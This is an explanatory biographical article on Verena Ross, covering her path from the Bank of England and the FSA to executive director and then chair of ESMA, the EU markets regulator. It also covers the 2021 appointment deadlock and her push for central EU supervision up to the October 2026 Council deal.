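# Verena Ross: her career from the Bank of England to chair of the EU markets regulator ESMA

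## From the Bank of England to ESMA's first executive director, 1994–2021

Verena Ross is a German financial regulator who chaired the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator and supervisor, from 1 November 2021 to 31 October 2026. She decided against a second term, according to *ESMA Chair Verena Ross To Step Down* (2025), Mondo Visione's reprint of ESMA's announcement. Carlo Comporti of Italy succeeded her the next day, though many online biographies still call her the chair. Before becoming chair, she ran ESMA from day to day for ten years as its first executive director. She had previously spent seventeen years in London, at the Bank of England and then at the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA).

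### What ESMA is and who runs it

A securities regulator oversees the markets where companies and governments raise money by selling shares and bonds, and where investors later trade them. It makes companies publish accurate information before they sell shares to the public, enforces rules on how brokers and fund managers treat customers, and pursues people who trade on inside information or rig prices. In the EU, national regulators still do most of this. From 2001 to 2010 they met in the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), which advised the European Commission but did not supervise firms itself.

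The 2008 financial crisis made that arrangement hard to defend, most clearly for credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors relied on these grades, sometimes without doing any checks of their own, yet for years little more than a voluntary code had governed the agencies. As late as 2006, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU supervision of credit rating agencies* (2015), the Commission thought that light regulation and self-regulation were enough. But in November 2008 it proposed a law on rating agencies and asked a group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, to rethink European financial supervision. In February 2009 the group recommended that a single European body supervise the agencies. ESMA opened in Paris on 1 January 2011, at the same time as sister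 authorities for banking and for insurance and pensions. Six months later it began supervising the agencies.

The Board of Supervisors holds most of the formal power at ESMA. Its voting members, the heads of the national regulators, adopt ESMA's guidelines, opinions, draft technical standards and decisions. The full-time chair prepares and leads the board's meetings, leads a smaller Management Board, and represents ESMA externally. The executive director manages the staff, drafts the budget and carries out the annual work programme. She sits on the Management Board without a vote, according to ESMA's *Årsrapport 2011* (2015), the Swedish edition of its first annual report. So during Ross's ten years as executive director, her staff did much of the drafting of ESMA's rules and decisions, but she did not have the power to adopt them.

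### London, 1994–2011

Ross studied in Hamburg, in Taipei and at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London. She holds a degree in Chinese studies and economics and a master's in economics (ESMA, 2021). She joined the Bank of England in 1994. Her first job there, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Nominates Verena Ross Executive Director* (2011), was as an economist covering East Asia. She then became a banking supervisor, an official who checks that individual banks hold enough capital and control their risks.

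In 1998 the British government moved banking supervision from the Bank to the new FSA. The Bank kept control of interest rates and a general watch over the stability of the financial system. The FSA was also taking over the supervision of insurers, brokers and exchanges from several separate bodies. Ross left the Bank that year to run the office of Sir Howard Davies, the FSA's executive chairman, rather than to continue supervising banks. City AM's *FSA boss to head EU watchdog* describes the post as chief of staff. She spent two years in it while Davies was putting the organisation together, and in 2011 ESMA hired her to manage a regulator at roughly the same stage.

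Ross joined the FSA when it was formed in 1998, as FX Markets' *FSA's Ross to become Esma's first executive director* reports. Some biographies give the date as 2000, but that is the year she left Davies's office. She also went briefly to Hong Kong in 2000 to advise the Securities and Futures Commission, the markets regulator there.

Back in London, she held several posts in the FSA's Markets Division, including Head of Market Infrastructure, according to *Verena Ross*, a biography on the website of EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority. Market infrastructure consists of the exchanges, clearing houses and settlement systems that handle a trade from the initial agreement until the money and securities change hands. She then became director of the Strategy and Risk Division.

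Her last London job was director of the International Division, which the FSA set up in a 2009 overhaul. She held it from October 2009 to May 2011, according to Gresham College's *Verena Ross*, and sat on the FSA's Executive Committee and its Executive Policy and Risk Committees. The division coordinated the FSA's work on EU and international committees and gave technical advice on policy from Brussels and elsewhere. Ross was therefore responsible for the FSA's side of European business while EU governments and the European Parliament were negotiating the law that created ESMA.

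She never worked at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which inherited the FSA's markets work and opened in 2013, almost two years after she had moved to Paris. When ESMA's board nominated her, the FCA did not yet have its final name. Mondo Visione's *FSA Appoints Martin Wheatley As Managing Director, Consumer And Markets Business Unit* (2011), an FSA announcement from the same month, still uses the name "Consumer Protection and Markets Authority".

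### The 2011 appointment

In January 2011, ESMA's Board of Supervisors elected Steven Maijoor, a director at the Dutch markets regulator, as chair. Miller, citing a Bloomberg story, reported in *FSA's Ross in battle for top EU regulator job* that Ross was competing with Maria Velentza, a European Commission official, and four others for the post of executive director. The board nominated Ross on 22 February.

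Parliament then had to confirm the choice. It held an open hearing on 17 March for the nominees to all three new authorities and approved Ross on 24 March, according to Mondo Visione's *The European Parliament Approves Verena Ross As ESMA's First Executive Director* (2011). She started on 1 June for a five-year term, renewable once. When she was nominated, she had said that ESMA's reputation would depend on its becoming a "strong, independent and smoothly managed body".

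Press accounts portrayed her, with some justification, as the City of London's preferred candidate. City AM reported "fury in the City" that none of the three new authorities had a British chair, followed by an intense lobbying campaign for Ross under George Osborne, then the UK's finance minister. European Sources Online's *UK head for new EU markets watchdog* (2011) presents the nomination as a response to British worries about continental influence over trading. Godwin (2011), in *Meet Verena Ross Esma's executive director*, called the post "a rare senior role for the City of London" and collected approving comments from two trade associations. Anthony Belchambers of the Futures and Options Association credited her with "lots of common sense and a good strong regulatory background".

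This shows that the British government campaigned for her and that the industry welcomed her warmly afterwards, but not that the City picked her. The UK's regulator was only one of 27 voting members on the board that chose her. Some of the coverage also overstated her seniority. City AM's headline called her the "boss" of the FSA, where she was one of several directors, and said she was taking charge of ESMA, where Maijoor would be the chair.

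### Building the authority

When Ross joined ESMA, it had been open for five months. It had been set up in a hurry, starting work barely three months after the final decision to create it in September 2010. It had inherited 35 staff from CESR. On 1 July 2011, a month after she started, it became the only supervisor of rating agencies in the EU.

Her foreword to the annual report for that first year is mostly about administration. ESMA moved across the Seine to new offices in the rue de Grenelle, adopted the EU's accounting system, and rewrote its purchasing and financial procedures to fit EU law. She and Maijoor reorganised the staff into divisions that matched ESMA's legal tasks and, after a long selection process, had a management team in place to lead them by the autumn. She gave particular thanks to Carlo Comporti, CESR's last secretary general, who had helped to set up ESMA before leaving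 at the end of 2011, and who would succeed her as chair fifteen years later.

ESMA's budget for 2011 was €16.96 million, with 60% paid by national regulators and 40% by the EU, based on the figures in its *Budget for 2011* (2011). ESMA spent a fifth less than that, which Ross called a good result for the first year of a new EU body. The underspend probably also reflected work that had not happened yet. ESMA (2011) had planned for 75 staff for the year but ended it with about 60, and Ross acknowledged that IT projects had fallen behind because the laws they were meant to support were late.

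In 2012 ESMA's budget rose by a fifth to €20.28 million, and its staff grew, by Ross's count, from about 60 to 100. ESMA's *Annual report 2012* (2015) gives an official total of 99, including 15 people who had received job offers but would only start work in 2013. ESMA expected to have 184 people on the premises by the end of 2013, in a space meant for 120, so Ross's team had to get the agreement of Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, to rent two more floors.

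As ESMA's authorising officer, Ross also controlled its spending and answered for it personally. Each year she signed a declaration that staff had used the funds properly. She let a few managers approve expenses of up to €8,000 on their own.

The most consistent measure of ESMA's growth under Ross is its number of "temporary agents", the EU's name for the fixed-contract staff who make up the core of such an agency. ESMA had 50 of them at the end of 2011. At the end of 2020, her last full year, it had 172, according to the European Parliament's *2020 discharge*, part of Parliament's yearly sign-off on the accounts of EU bodies. A year later it had 213, according to Parltrack, a site that follows parliamentary procedures. The number of posts grew faster than ESMA could fill them, and nearly a quarter of the 226 that the EU budget allowed in 2020 were vacant. Parliament approved the accounts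 for 2021, when Ross and her successor each served part of the year, by 555 votes to 38, according to the European Parliament (2023).

ESMA's budget grew about fourfold, to €67.3 million in *Budget 2022*, the first for a full year after Ross left as executive director. Fees also became a larger share of it. In 2011 ESMA charged firms nothing. In 2012 rating agencies began to pay for their own supervision, and their fees covered 15% of the budget. By 2022 fees from supervised firms covered about 32%, including some for tasks ESMA had just been given.

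### Supervising rating agencies and trade repositories

Those fees reflect the biggest change in ESMA's purpose. CESR had coordinated other regulators, whereas ESMA could supervise firms directly by authorising, inspecting and fining them. By the end of 2011, 16 rating agencies were registered, including the three large ones, and ESMA's inspectors made their first on-site visits that December. They found shortcomings at each of the major agencies, and ESMA published the findings in March 2012. In 2014 it took its first enforcement decision against an agency, over failings in internal controls, as Hedgeweek reported.

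Trade repositories, companies that keep central records of derivatives trades, followed in 2013. Before the crisis, regulators often could not see who owed what to whom in these markets, so a new EU law made traders report their deals. The law gave ESMA several new duties at once, and in January 2013 Ross sent EU finance ministers a paper on the staff and money these would require, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Report on staffing and resources* (2013).

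ESMA decided as a body whether to register or penalise a credit rating agency. Ross's job was to find the supervisors, pay for them and organise their work. She went beyond her job description by chairing the technical committee on credit rating agencies herself, although senior people from the national regulators chaired nearly all of ESMA's policy committees. Her committee prepared the technical standards for the agencies and worked with regulators outside the EU who oversaw the same firms.

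### Renewal, and a visit from the auditors

On 24 September 2015 the Board of Supervisors extended both Maijoor's and Ross's terms by five years, based on an evaluation of their work. Maijoor's extension also needed the consent of Parliament, which approved it by 498 votes to 121, according to the European Parliament's *European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)*. Ross's needed only the board's decision, as Mondo Visione's *ESMA Chair Steven Maijoor And Executive Director Verena Ross Extended* (2015) shows.

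She nevertheless appeared before Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (ECON), which questions ESMA's leaders, on 17 November. In *Statement of ESMA's Executive Director*, Ross (2015) credited ESMA with delivering the rules, setting up the supervision of rating agencies and trade repositories, and making progress on analysing risk. She said she had personally been "most focused on the day-to-day running": setting up and recruiting the management team, managing staff and budget, and planning the work programme and seeing it through.

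Most of her statement was about ESMA's future work. She told the committee that the years of writing rules were coming to an end and that the hard part would be making them work. ESMA would have to build IT systems for the whole EU, since 27 national regulators had agreed to let it build and run some of the systems that the new trading rules required. It would also have to work on supervisory convergence, which means getting national regulators to apply the same rules in the same way, so that firms could not shop around for the most lenient treatment. The third task was to use the data that regulators had begun to collect, though she expected its quality to remain a problem. She did not ask for a bigger budget. She expected money to stay tight and promised to set priorities rigorously and to be open about what ESMA could deliver.

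One week later, on 24 November, the European Court of Auditors, which checks how EU bodies spend money and do their jobs, adopted its report on ESMA and the rating agencies. The report came out around the start of February 2016 and covered July 2011 to September 2015, all of it under Ross's management. The auditors concluded that ESMA had laid "good foundations" in a short time but still had room for improvement.

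EU law requires a rating agency's methods to be rigorous, systematic, continuous and open to validation against past results. In the registration files that the auditors examined, ESMA's staff had mostly documented only whether the methods were rigorous. ESMA had a sound procedure for identifying risks, but the auditors often could not tell from the files why it had moved a risk up or down the list, or why it had investigated some high-risk areas only lightly. It had not yet examined certain conflicts of interest, in particular rating analysts' trading on their own account. It also lacked an IT tool designed to handle its huge volume of supervisory information, although Ross had recently told ECON that ESMA was delivering IT projects successfully.

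Not all of this was ESMA's fault. The auditors thought the law was unclear on how to judge a rating method, and they acknowledged that ESMA's resources made it hard to meet every requirement. They were also auditing the institution and did not judge Ross herself. But many of their criticisms concerned record-keeping, internal procedures and IT, which are much more the executive director's responsibility than the board's.

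ESMA (2016) publicly welcomed the report and made one firm promise, to keep better records of its analysis and decisions on registration, risk, ongoing supervision and investigations. It said only that it would consider the other recommendations as it reviewed its practices.

### Departure at the ten-year limit

The law allowed an executive director at most two terms. On 12 March 2021 the board chose Natasha Cazenave, deputy secretary general of the French markets regulator, the Autorité des Marchés Financiers, to succeed Ross, subject to Parliament's confirmation. ESMA (2021) announced that Ross would step down on 29 May, having served the maximum term. Cazenave took over on 1 June. Ross was a candidate for chair, and that contest was still unresolved.

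## How Ross was appointed chair in 2021

In 2011, ESMA's Board of Supervisors chose the chair, subject to Parliament's approval. A revised ESMA Regulation, in force from 1 January 2020, gave that choice to the Council and allowed the board only to suggest names. Ross was the first ESMA chair appointed under the new procedure. She took office more than fifteen months after the job was advertised.

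### The procedure

ESMA first advertises the post as an open competition in the EU's Official Journal. The Board of Supervisors, with the Commission's help, draws up a shortlist of qualified candidates and sends it to the Council and Parliament. The Council then chooses one of them, in practice through a secret ballot of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, who meet in a committee called Coreper. ECON questions the candidate at a hearing and votes, and then the full Parliament votes. If Parliament confirms the candidate, the Council formally appoints them for a five-year term, renewable once.

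The criteria are in Article 48(2) of the Regulation, which ESMA (2020) quoted when it announced the shortlist. The choice must rest on "merit, skills, knowledge of financial market participants and of markets", and on "experience relevant to financial supervision and regulation". The open competition must "respect the principle of gender balance", but this is not one of the qualities listed for candidates. The article leaves open how much gender balance should count when a shortlist includes both men and women, as it did in 2021.

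### The shortlist

ESMA published its vacancy notice on 15 July 2020. On 26 November the board put forward Maria Luís Albuquerque, a former finance minister of Portugal; Carmine Di Noia, a commissioner at Consob, the Italian markets regulator; and Ross. The board wanted the new chair to start on 1 April 2021, the day after Steven Maijoor's second term ended, which gave the Council and Parliament about four months to decide.

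Ross's supporters mostly pointed to her ten years as executive director. Markus Ferber, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP), said she knew ESMA "like the back of her hand", according to Jones's Reuters report. In *Shameful blockade is over*, Sven Giegold, a German Green MEP who had led Parliament's work on the law creating ESMA, called her the last remaining executive from the founding days of the three European authorities.

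But Di Noia also had experience at ESMA. He was an alternate member of its Board of Supervisors and chaired two of its committees, one on economic and market analysis and one on how trades are completed after the two sides agree them, according to Consob's *Carmine Di Noia*. He had a PhD in economics from the University of Pennsylvania. Before becoming a commissioner, he spent nearly 11 years as deputy director general of Assonime, an association of Italian companies, according to Global Trading's *ESMA announces shortlist for chair of the management board to succeed Maijoor* (2020), so he had also seen regulation from the companies' side.

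Ross and Di Noia seem to have been similarly qualified. Di Noia's experience arguably fitted the job better, because the chair has to get the heads of national regulators to agree and he came from a national regulator, whereas Ross had been managing ESMA's staff and budget without a vote on its boards. But she had also chaired ESMA's committee on rating agencies and, before that, run the FSA's side of European negotiations.

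Albuquerque's strength was political. She had been Portugal's finance minister and sat in its parliament, and ESMA's chair spends a good deal of time with ministers and MEPs. She had less direct experience of supervising markets than the other two candidates. By July 2021 she was no longer under consideration. She later became the EU's commissioner for financial services.

Di Noia seems to have been the board's first choice. Jones reported that he "had topped the shortlist", and Agence Europe's *Verena Ross to take over as head of ESMA on 1 November* (2021) reported that Ross was not the board's first choice. The published list doesn't show the ranking because ESMA put the names in alphabetical order. Agence Europe's notice contains two mistakes: it calls Di Noia the head of Consob and places Ross at the FCA instead of the FSA. But the ranking is probably right, since two news agencies reported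 it.

If so, the new procedure may well have kept Di Noia from getting the job. Under the old one, the board would have picked him, and Parliament could have stopped him only by voting him down. MEPs had shown little willingness to do that in March 2019, when they voted on José Manuel Campa. The board of ESMA's sister authority for banking had chosen him as its chair the month before. MEPs deplored the fact that every candidate was a man but approved him by 287 votes to 179, with 81 abstentions, according to the European Parliament.

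### The deadlock

The Council had not chosen a chair by April. Anneli Tuominen, ESMA's vice-chair and the director-general of Finland's financial regulator, took over on 1 April, as ESMA (2021) had announced the day before. She was interim chair for seven months. Ross stepped down as executive director at the end of May, so she held neither of ESMA's top jobs for the last five of those months.

Bloomberg (2021) attributed the delay to a "political standoff" in the Council. According to Giegold, the Italian government in particular was pushing for Di Noia. Bloomberg's *Europe Taps Germany's Ross to Run Financial Markets Regulator* (2021) reported that some officials wanted Ross, partly for gender parity. When the board drew up its shortlist, no woman had chaired any of the three European supervisory authorities, and MEPs were losing patience. Parliament had passed a resolution on gender balance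 in EU economic and monetary appointments in 2019, on the same day that it approved Campa.

In early July Evelyn Regner, an Austrian social democrat who chaired Parliament's women's rights committee, wrote to the Slovenian government, which had just taken over the Council's rotating presidency from Portugal. Women directed only 10 of 37 EU institutions, she wrote, "which is why a woman candidate should see preferential treatment". Since only Di Noia and Ross were left, she was in effect asking for Ross. Her request went further than Article 48(2), which requires a competition that respects gender balance but does not require the Council to prefer a woman.

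After the decision, the Italian association Meritocrazia Italia complained that merit ought to prevail in Europe. It argued that Di Noia's record and widely recognised skills had kept him at the top of the shortlist for months, according to Road TV Italia's *Meritocrazia Italia*. The complaint has some force if the board ranked him first. But the board had also judged Ross qualified, and the Regulation leaves the choice among qualified candidates to the Council. Gender clearly helped her with many MEPs, but the public record does not show whether it decided any government's vote.

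Tuominen's criticism of the delay is the most telling because she had no obvious stake in who won. In a statement on 1 July, she said that the Portuguese presidency had rebuffed her attempts to meet it about the appointment. She warned that the uncertainty could weaken ESMA's "ability to effectively deliver on its mandate". Andrej Šircelj, Slovenia's finance minister, then told ECON that the Council would probably choose someone by September at the latest.

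MEPs criticised the delay more strongly. Giegold called it "shameful" and said he could not remember a top European official being treated so badly in the previous 12 years. Luis Garicano, a Spanish liberal, accused the Council of "playing petty political games with the lives of others" in a statement from his group, Renew Europe. Neither was neutral, since Renew Europe had supported Ross's candidacy (Aziz-Rohlje, 2021, *Renew Europe welcomes Committee approval of Verena Ross as ESMA chair*) and Giegold plainly wanted her too.

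Tuominen was leading ESMA, a new executive director had started in June, and the staff were preparing to supervise several more kinds of firm from 2022, so Giegold also went too far in saying that ESMA had been without leadership. But it had no chair who could expect to be there the following year. The timing was awkward because ESMA was then assessing whether clearing houses in London, which stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives and guarantee their trades, had become so important to the EU that some of their business should move there.

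### The ballot

The ambassadors finally voted on 22 September and chose Ross over Di Noia, as Agence Europe's *EU Council nominates Verena Ross as candidate for ESMA Chair* reported. The ballot was secret, and press reports gave neither a tally nor any country's vote. Italy is known to have promoted Di Noia, but it is not known how hard Germany campaigned for Ross.

It is also unclear what ended the standoff. *EU ambassadors' vote for chair of markets watchdog likely on July 22* (Roux, 2026) reports that a simple majority of 14 countries was enough for the same decision in 2026. If the threshold was the same in 2021, Italy could not have blocked Ross alone. Perhaps neither candidate had 14 firm votes, or perhaps the Portuguese presidency preferred to wait for agreement rather than force a vote. Slovenia held a vote within three months of taking over the presidency, which fits the second explanation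 slightly better but is weak evidence.

### The hearing and confirmation

The Council formally proposed Ross on 29 September, and Parliament's ECON committee held its hearing the next day, according to the European Parliament's *Appointment of the Chairperson of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA)* (2021). Agence Europe reported in *MEPs support appointment of Verena Ross as head of ESMA* (2021) that the committee backed her by 46 votes to 6, with 5 abstentions.

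The clearest commitment on record from the hearing concerns climate change and credit ratings, and is reported by the MEP who asked for it. Giegold (2021), in *New ESMA chair*, complained that some of the world's largest emitters of carbon dioxide still received high ratings, although he thought the Paris climate agreement had doomed their business models. He argued that competition was not correcting the error because the big agencies all rated such companies in much the same way.

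Until then, ESMA had mainly looked at what the agencies disclosed about how their methods treated environmental, social and governance risks. According to Giegold, Ross said ESMA would in future also examine more closely whether the agencies properly considered all relevant factors, especially climate and environmental risks.

He wrote in his headline that she wanted to make credit ratings "climate-proof", which is stronger than the promise he described. A supervisor can check whether an agency has considered a risk without deciding how much that risk should lower a rating, and EU law bars ESMA from interfering with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. Even so, she was offering to examine the agencies' methods more closely than ESMA had before. Giegold welcomed this as "a good first step".

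On 5 October the full Parliament approved Ross by 555 votes to 56, with 81 abstentions (European Parliament, *European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA): appointment of the Chairperson*, 2021). About 80% of those taking part backed her, the same share as in ECON and far more than Campa had received. The Council appointed her on 15 October. In a statement that day, she spoke in general terms of making sure that European markets "support the financial needs of its companies and citizens" (ESMA, *Verena Ross appointed Chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority*, 2021). She took office on 1 November.

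Getting from the shortlist to the ambassadors' ballot took almost ten months, and the formal appointment came only 23 days later, so nearly all of the delay was the Council's. On 14 October, Tuominen (2021), in *Opening Statement*, thanked MEPs for their "swift co-operation" and told them that the process would "need to be streamlined" if the EU wanted good candidates in future, including from the private sector. Few people working at a bank or an exchange could let their employer read that they were hoping to leave, and then wait most of a year for an answer.

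### The choice of Carlo Comporti in 2026

The next contest, held after Ross decided not to seek a second term, went much faster. In May 2026 the board shortlisted two candidates, Karen Dortea Abelskov of Denmark and Carlo Comporti of Italy, and the new chair was due to start on 1 November, the day after Ross's term ended (ESMA, 2026). Both candidates were members of ESMA's board. Comporti had returned to Consob as a commissioner on 7 February 2022, the day Di Noia's term there ended.

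The ambassadors interviewed both candidates and voted on 22 July 2026, about two months after the shortlist. Torbidoni (2026) reported in *The EU-27 choose Italian Comporti to head ESMA* that Comporti won the secret ballot by 17 votes to 10. National governments were no less involved than in 2021. A week before the vote, Roux reported that they were divided over Comporti. Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, said he had been working on the appointment for four months, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Carlo Comporti elected to ESMA*. Governments can therefore disagree without causing a long vacancy, since the July vote left enough time for the remaining steps.

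This time the governments had picked a man over a woman, and MEPs approved their choice. ECON endorsed Comporti by 43 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament committee backs new leaders for financial market regulation* (2026). The full Parliament approved him on 15 September by 527 votes to 52, with 86 abstentions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Esma*. The result was very close to the one Ross had received. The Council appointed him on 9 October, three weeks before Ross was due to leave.

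## What she did with the office: remit and priorities, 2021–2026

Ross gained influence when she became chair, but she still could not decide much alone. She could choose what to say in public and try to get the heads of the national regulators to agree. The Board of Supervisors decided on rules, guidelines and penalties, as it had when she was executive director. It also decided on senior appointments, and in late 2025 it elected two new members of the Management Board and gave Natasha Cazenave a second term as executive director, according to ESMA's *Spotlight on Markets* (2025). Ross chaired the Management Board, but its six other voting members all came from national regulators.

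ESMA's policy positions also depended on the board. In May 2024 ESMA published 20 recommendations for making EU capital markets more attractive, and that October Ross stressed to ECON that the entire board had endorsed them. It is therefore hard to credit her personally with what ESMA did in these years, and her speeches are a better guide to what she wanted.

ESMA's strategy for 2023–2028, adopted under Ross, has three priorities: effective markets and financial stability, stronger supervision, and the protection of retail investors (individuals who invest their own money). Sustainable finance and the use of technology and data, including artificial intelligence, are part of all three. These priorities cover almost everything a markets regulator does, so the work she pushed hardest is a better guide to her chairmanship.

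Some of that work was carried over from earlier, such as the assessment of London's clearing houses. ESMA never cut EU firms off from them. In late 2025 it extended its recognition of LCH Limited, one of the clearing houses it considers systemically important to the EU, until June 2028. A new EU law required some firms to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the EU, and ESMA wrote the detailed standards. Ross told ECON in November 2025 that these would help reduce reliance on clearing houses abroad.

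### Fund costs, green labels, settlement and crypto

In October 2024 Ross told ECON that EU citizens needed "simpler products and better advice at fair costs". A year later ESMA published its first comprehensive study of what people pay to invest in funds. For UCITS, the EU's standard type of fund for the general public, 48% of the total cost went on distribution, which is what banks, advisers and online platforms charge for selling the fund. Some fund companies also pay the seller a commission, known as an inducement, which made up as much as 45% of the fund's ongoing costs.

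ESMA blamed the high costs mainly on banks and investment firms dominating fund sales in many countries. Online platforms that only carry out customers' orders were cheaper, but they give no advice. ESMA and the national regulators then planned a joint review for 2026 of whether commissions and staff pay influence which products firms offer. The review is a sensible next step, but it is too early to credit Ross with making funds cheaper.

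Ross also wanted to make investing easier. She told a Belgian financial forum that ESMA was studying the "investor journey", the steps a customer goes through before buying a product, and would consider easing some requirements (Ross, 2025). Many of those steps exist to protect the customer, so this aim could easily conflict with the first one.

Ross argued that people would stop investing in sustainable funds if greenwashing, or misleading environmental claims, meant they could not trust the labels. In 2024 ESMA issued guidelines requiring funds with "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) or similar terms in their names to hold investments that justify the name. ESMA later examined nearly 1,000 notices that the 25 largest EU asset managers had sent to investors in response. Of the funds in those notices, 64% had changed their names and 56% had changed their investment policies to focus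 more on sustainability.

Most of the name changes removed the green wording, and funds with larger fossil fuel holdings were more likely to change their names. This made the names more accurate but did not necessarily make the funds greener. Funds that kept the wording also reduced their share of fossil fuel holdings more than other funds did. But this is ESMA's evaluation of its own guidelines, and the notices came only from very large managers.

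The guidelines also left enforcement to the national regulators, since ESMA cannot fine a fund manager for a misleading name. In her 2024 statement, Ross pointed to ESMA's final report on greenwashing. It reviewed how national regulators were responding and listed further steps for them, ESMA and the Commission, but such a report does little to make a reluctant national regulator act.

Settlement, when the shares and the money change hands, normally takes place two business days after a trade in the EU. Until then, each side risks the other failing to deliver. ESMA worked with the Commission and the European Central Bank on cutting the gap to one day, known as T+1. The US made this change in May 2024, and the EU is due to follow on 11 October 2027. Ross presented the EU's move mainly as a matter of efficiency and international competitiveness.

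Crypto required far more coordination. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires exchanges and other crypto firms to get authorisation from a national regulator, after which they can serve customers across the EU. Firms have a reason to apply wherever the checks are lightest, and one careless regulator can expose investors in 26 other countries. Ross worried about this "regulatory arbitrage". She also told ECON that her mantra was "there is no such thing as a safe crypto-asset".

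ESMA drafted technical standards for authorisation, gave national regulators guidance and brought their experts together to discuss individual applications. It also told crypto firms to stop offering services in stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value) that did not comply with MiCA. The clearest result Ross could point to, which she reported in November 2025, was that major EU exchanges then delisted several prominent ones. It is less clear whether national regulators had become as strict as each other in authorising firms. In 2024 she had said of their cooperation, "I am not saying it is easy", and by late 2025 she wanted ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms itself.

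### Her case for central supervision

Over about a year, Ross came to call openly for ESMA to supervise more firms. In October 2024 she told ECON that the EU needed "strong and effective supervision", but did not ask for ESMA's role to grow. In September 2025 Maria Luís Albuquerque, Ross's former rival for the chair and by then a European commissioner, said the Commission would propose expanding it. In Brussels the next month, Ross strongly welcomed the plan. In November she openly made the case to ECON for the first time, saying it was clearest for clearing houses, stock exchanges, large crypto firms and central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns which securities.

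Ross argued that supervision should depend on how firms operate. A broker with customers in one country is best supervised there, and she wanted to keep supervisory convergence for such firms. But a large exchange group may run markets in several countries and answer to a different regulator in each. Those regulators can ask for the same information several times or interpret the same rule differently, and none of them sees the whole group. ESMA can try to bring them into line, but only through long negotiations. A single supervisor could set its expectations once and would see risks building up across the group.

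In the spring of 2026 she emphasised the drawbacks of convergence more. She told Roux (2026), in *EU-level oversight better than convergence for key market players, Ross says*, that it is "very resource-intensive and can sometimes lead to uneven outcomes". In *From experience to execution*, Ross (2026) went further, writing that in some areas keeping 27 regulators aligned may cost more than supervising the firms centrally.

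This is plausible, but she did not give a figure for either cost. In her Brussels speech, she cited one estimate that fragmentation had cost Europe nearly €8 trillion in lost output over 30 years, and International Monetary Fund research that likened its effect to a 110% tariff on services. Both figures cover fragmentation in general and do not isolate the part that comes from having many supervisors.

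She also argued that ESMA was ready. By May 2026 it supervised more than 50 firms in 21 countries, according to Ross (2026), in *Opening speech*, and it had repeatedly taken on new types of firm since 2011. ESMA does have this experience, although the European Court of Auditors had found gaps in its early supervision of rating agencies. The new task would also be riskier, because markets can carry on if a rating agency stops work for a day, but many trades cannot be completed if a large clearing house does.

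### What the package would move, and who objected

The Commission published the market integration package on 4 December 2025, proposing that ESMA directly supervise "significant" trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories, along with all crypto firms authorised under MiCA. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the tests of significance include a firm's market share and whether it belongs to a group with other infrastructure firms. Exchange groups could also choose to run markets across the EU under a single licence. ESMA would not directly supervise large asset managers, but it would get stronger tools to make national supervision of them more consistent.

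The package would also create an executive board of full-time, independent members to take ESMA's decisions on individual firms, while the Board of Supervisors would remain responsible for rules and strategy. A national regulator would no longer vote on whether, for example, an exchange in its own country had broken the rules.

According to another note from the Council of the EU, when the member states first discussed the package between December 2025 and January 2026, most supported the aim of reducing fragmentation but were divided over ESMA's supervision of trading venues. Tageblatt's *Kapitalmarktunion* (2026) reported that Luxembourg feared its regulator would lose wide powers and its financial centre would suffer. Germany wanted to keep parts of Deutsche Börse, the Frankfurt exchange group, under national control.

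Belgium had the most specific worry, which concerned Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels that holds about €200 billion of frozen Russian reserves. According to Mulder (2026) in *EU Friday*, a lobbying consultancy's newsletter, Prime Minister Bart De Wever argued that supervising Euroclear from Brussels made Belgian taxpayers a little less likely to have to pay if Russia ever got the money back.

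Ross answered some of these concerns. She said that national regulators knew their markets and investors and that ESMA would keep drawing on their expertise, in response to fears that a supervisor in Paris would be too far from local markets. Ross (2025), in *Keynote speech*, told a Dublin audience that EU-level supervision should not be seen as "a dilution of national competencies". She compared it to Irish rugby, in which the provinces keep their identities but are stronger when they play together as Ireland.

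The comparison was tactful but not quite right, because the national regulators would lose their power over the firms that moved. Ross was more candid in June 2026, at the annual convention of the Federation of European Securities Exchanges (FESE). In *Keynote speech*, Ross (2026) said that after a short transition ESMA should be "the single supervisor", with unambiguous accountability. But she was still talking about who should decide, and in all these speeches she did not address Belgium's question of who should pay if a firm supervised by ESMA runs into trouble.

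The exchanges mainly feared ending up with two supervisors. In its position paper, FESE (2026) asked lawmakers to avoid overlapping layers of supervision, repeated requests for information and double fees. Ross's call for a single supervisor largely met this objection. She told the convention that the Commission's plan was in line with a statement FESE and the clearing houses' association had issued the week before. She warned against compromises that were "half-hearted and blur responsibilities".

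Her own board may have been hard to persuade, since its voting members ran the regulators that stood to lose powers. In May, at ESMA's fifteenth anniversary conference, she said that progress "around the ESMA Board" did not always come easily, and that one sometimes had to shake the tree, even if that disturbed "those who are quite comfortable sitting in its branches".

### The deal of 9 October 2026

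Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July 2026, and its finance minister, Simon Harris, brokered a deal among the member states on 9 October. Belgium was the only country to abstain. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) sets out the main terms. ESMA would supervise the most significant cross-border trading venues, clearing houses and securities depositories. It would also immediately take over supervision of the most significant cross-border crypto firms, of which Mulder says there are ten to fifteen. The Commission had proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto firms. The new executive board would have a chair and five independent members.

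Everything else stays with the national regulators, including some well-known exchanges. Euronews' *Germany shields parts of Deutsche Börse from EU oversight* (2026) reported that Germany won an exemption for Deutsche Börse's domestically focused trading venues. The German push also removed three other operators from ESMA's oversight, including the Spanish exchange group BME, according to *Council plans take Aquis, BME out of Esma oversight* (Thiruchelvam, 2026). These exemptions may not last, because the Commission would have to review the criteria for trading venues after two years.

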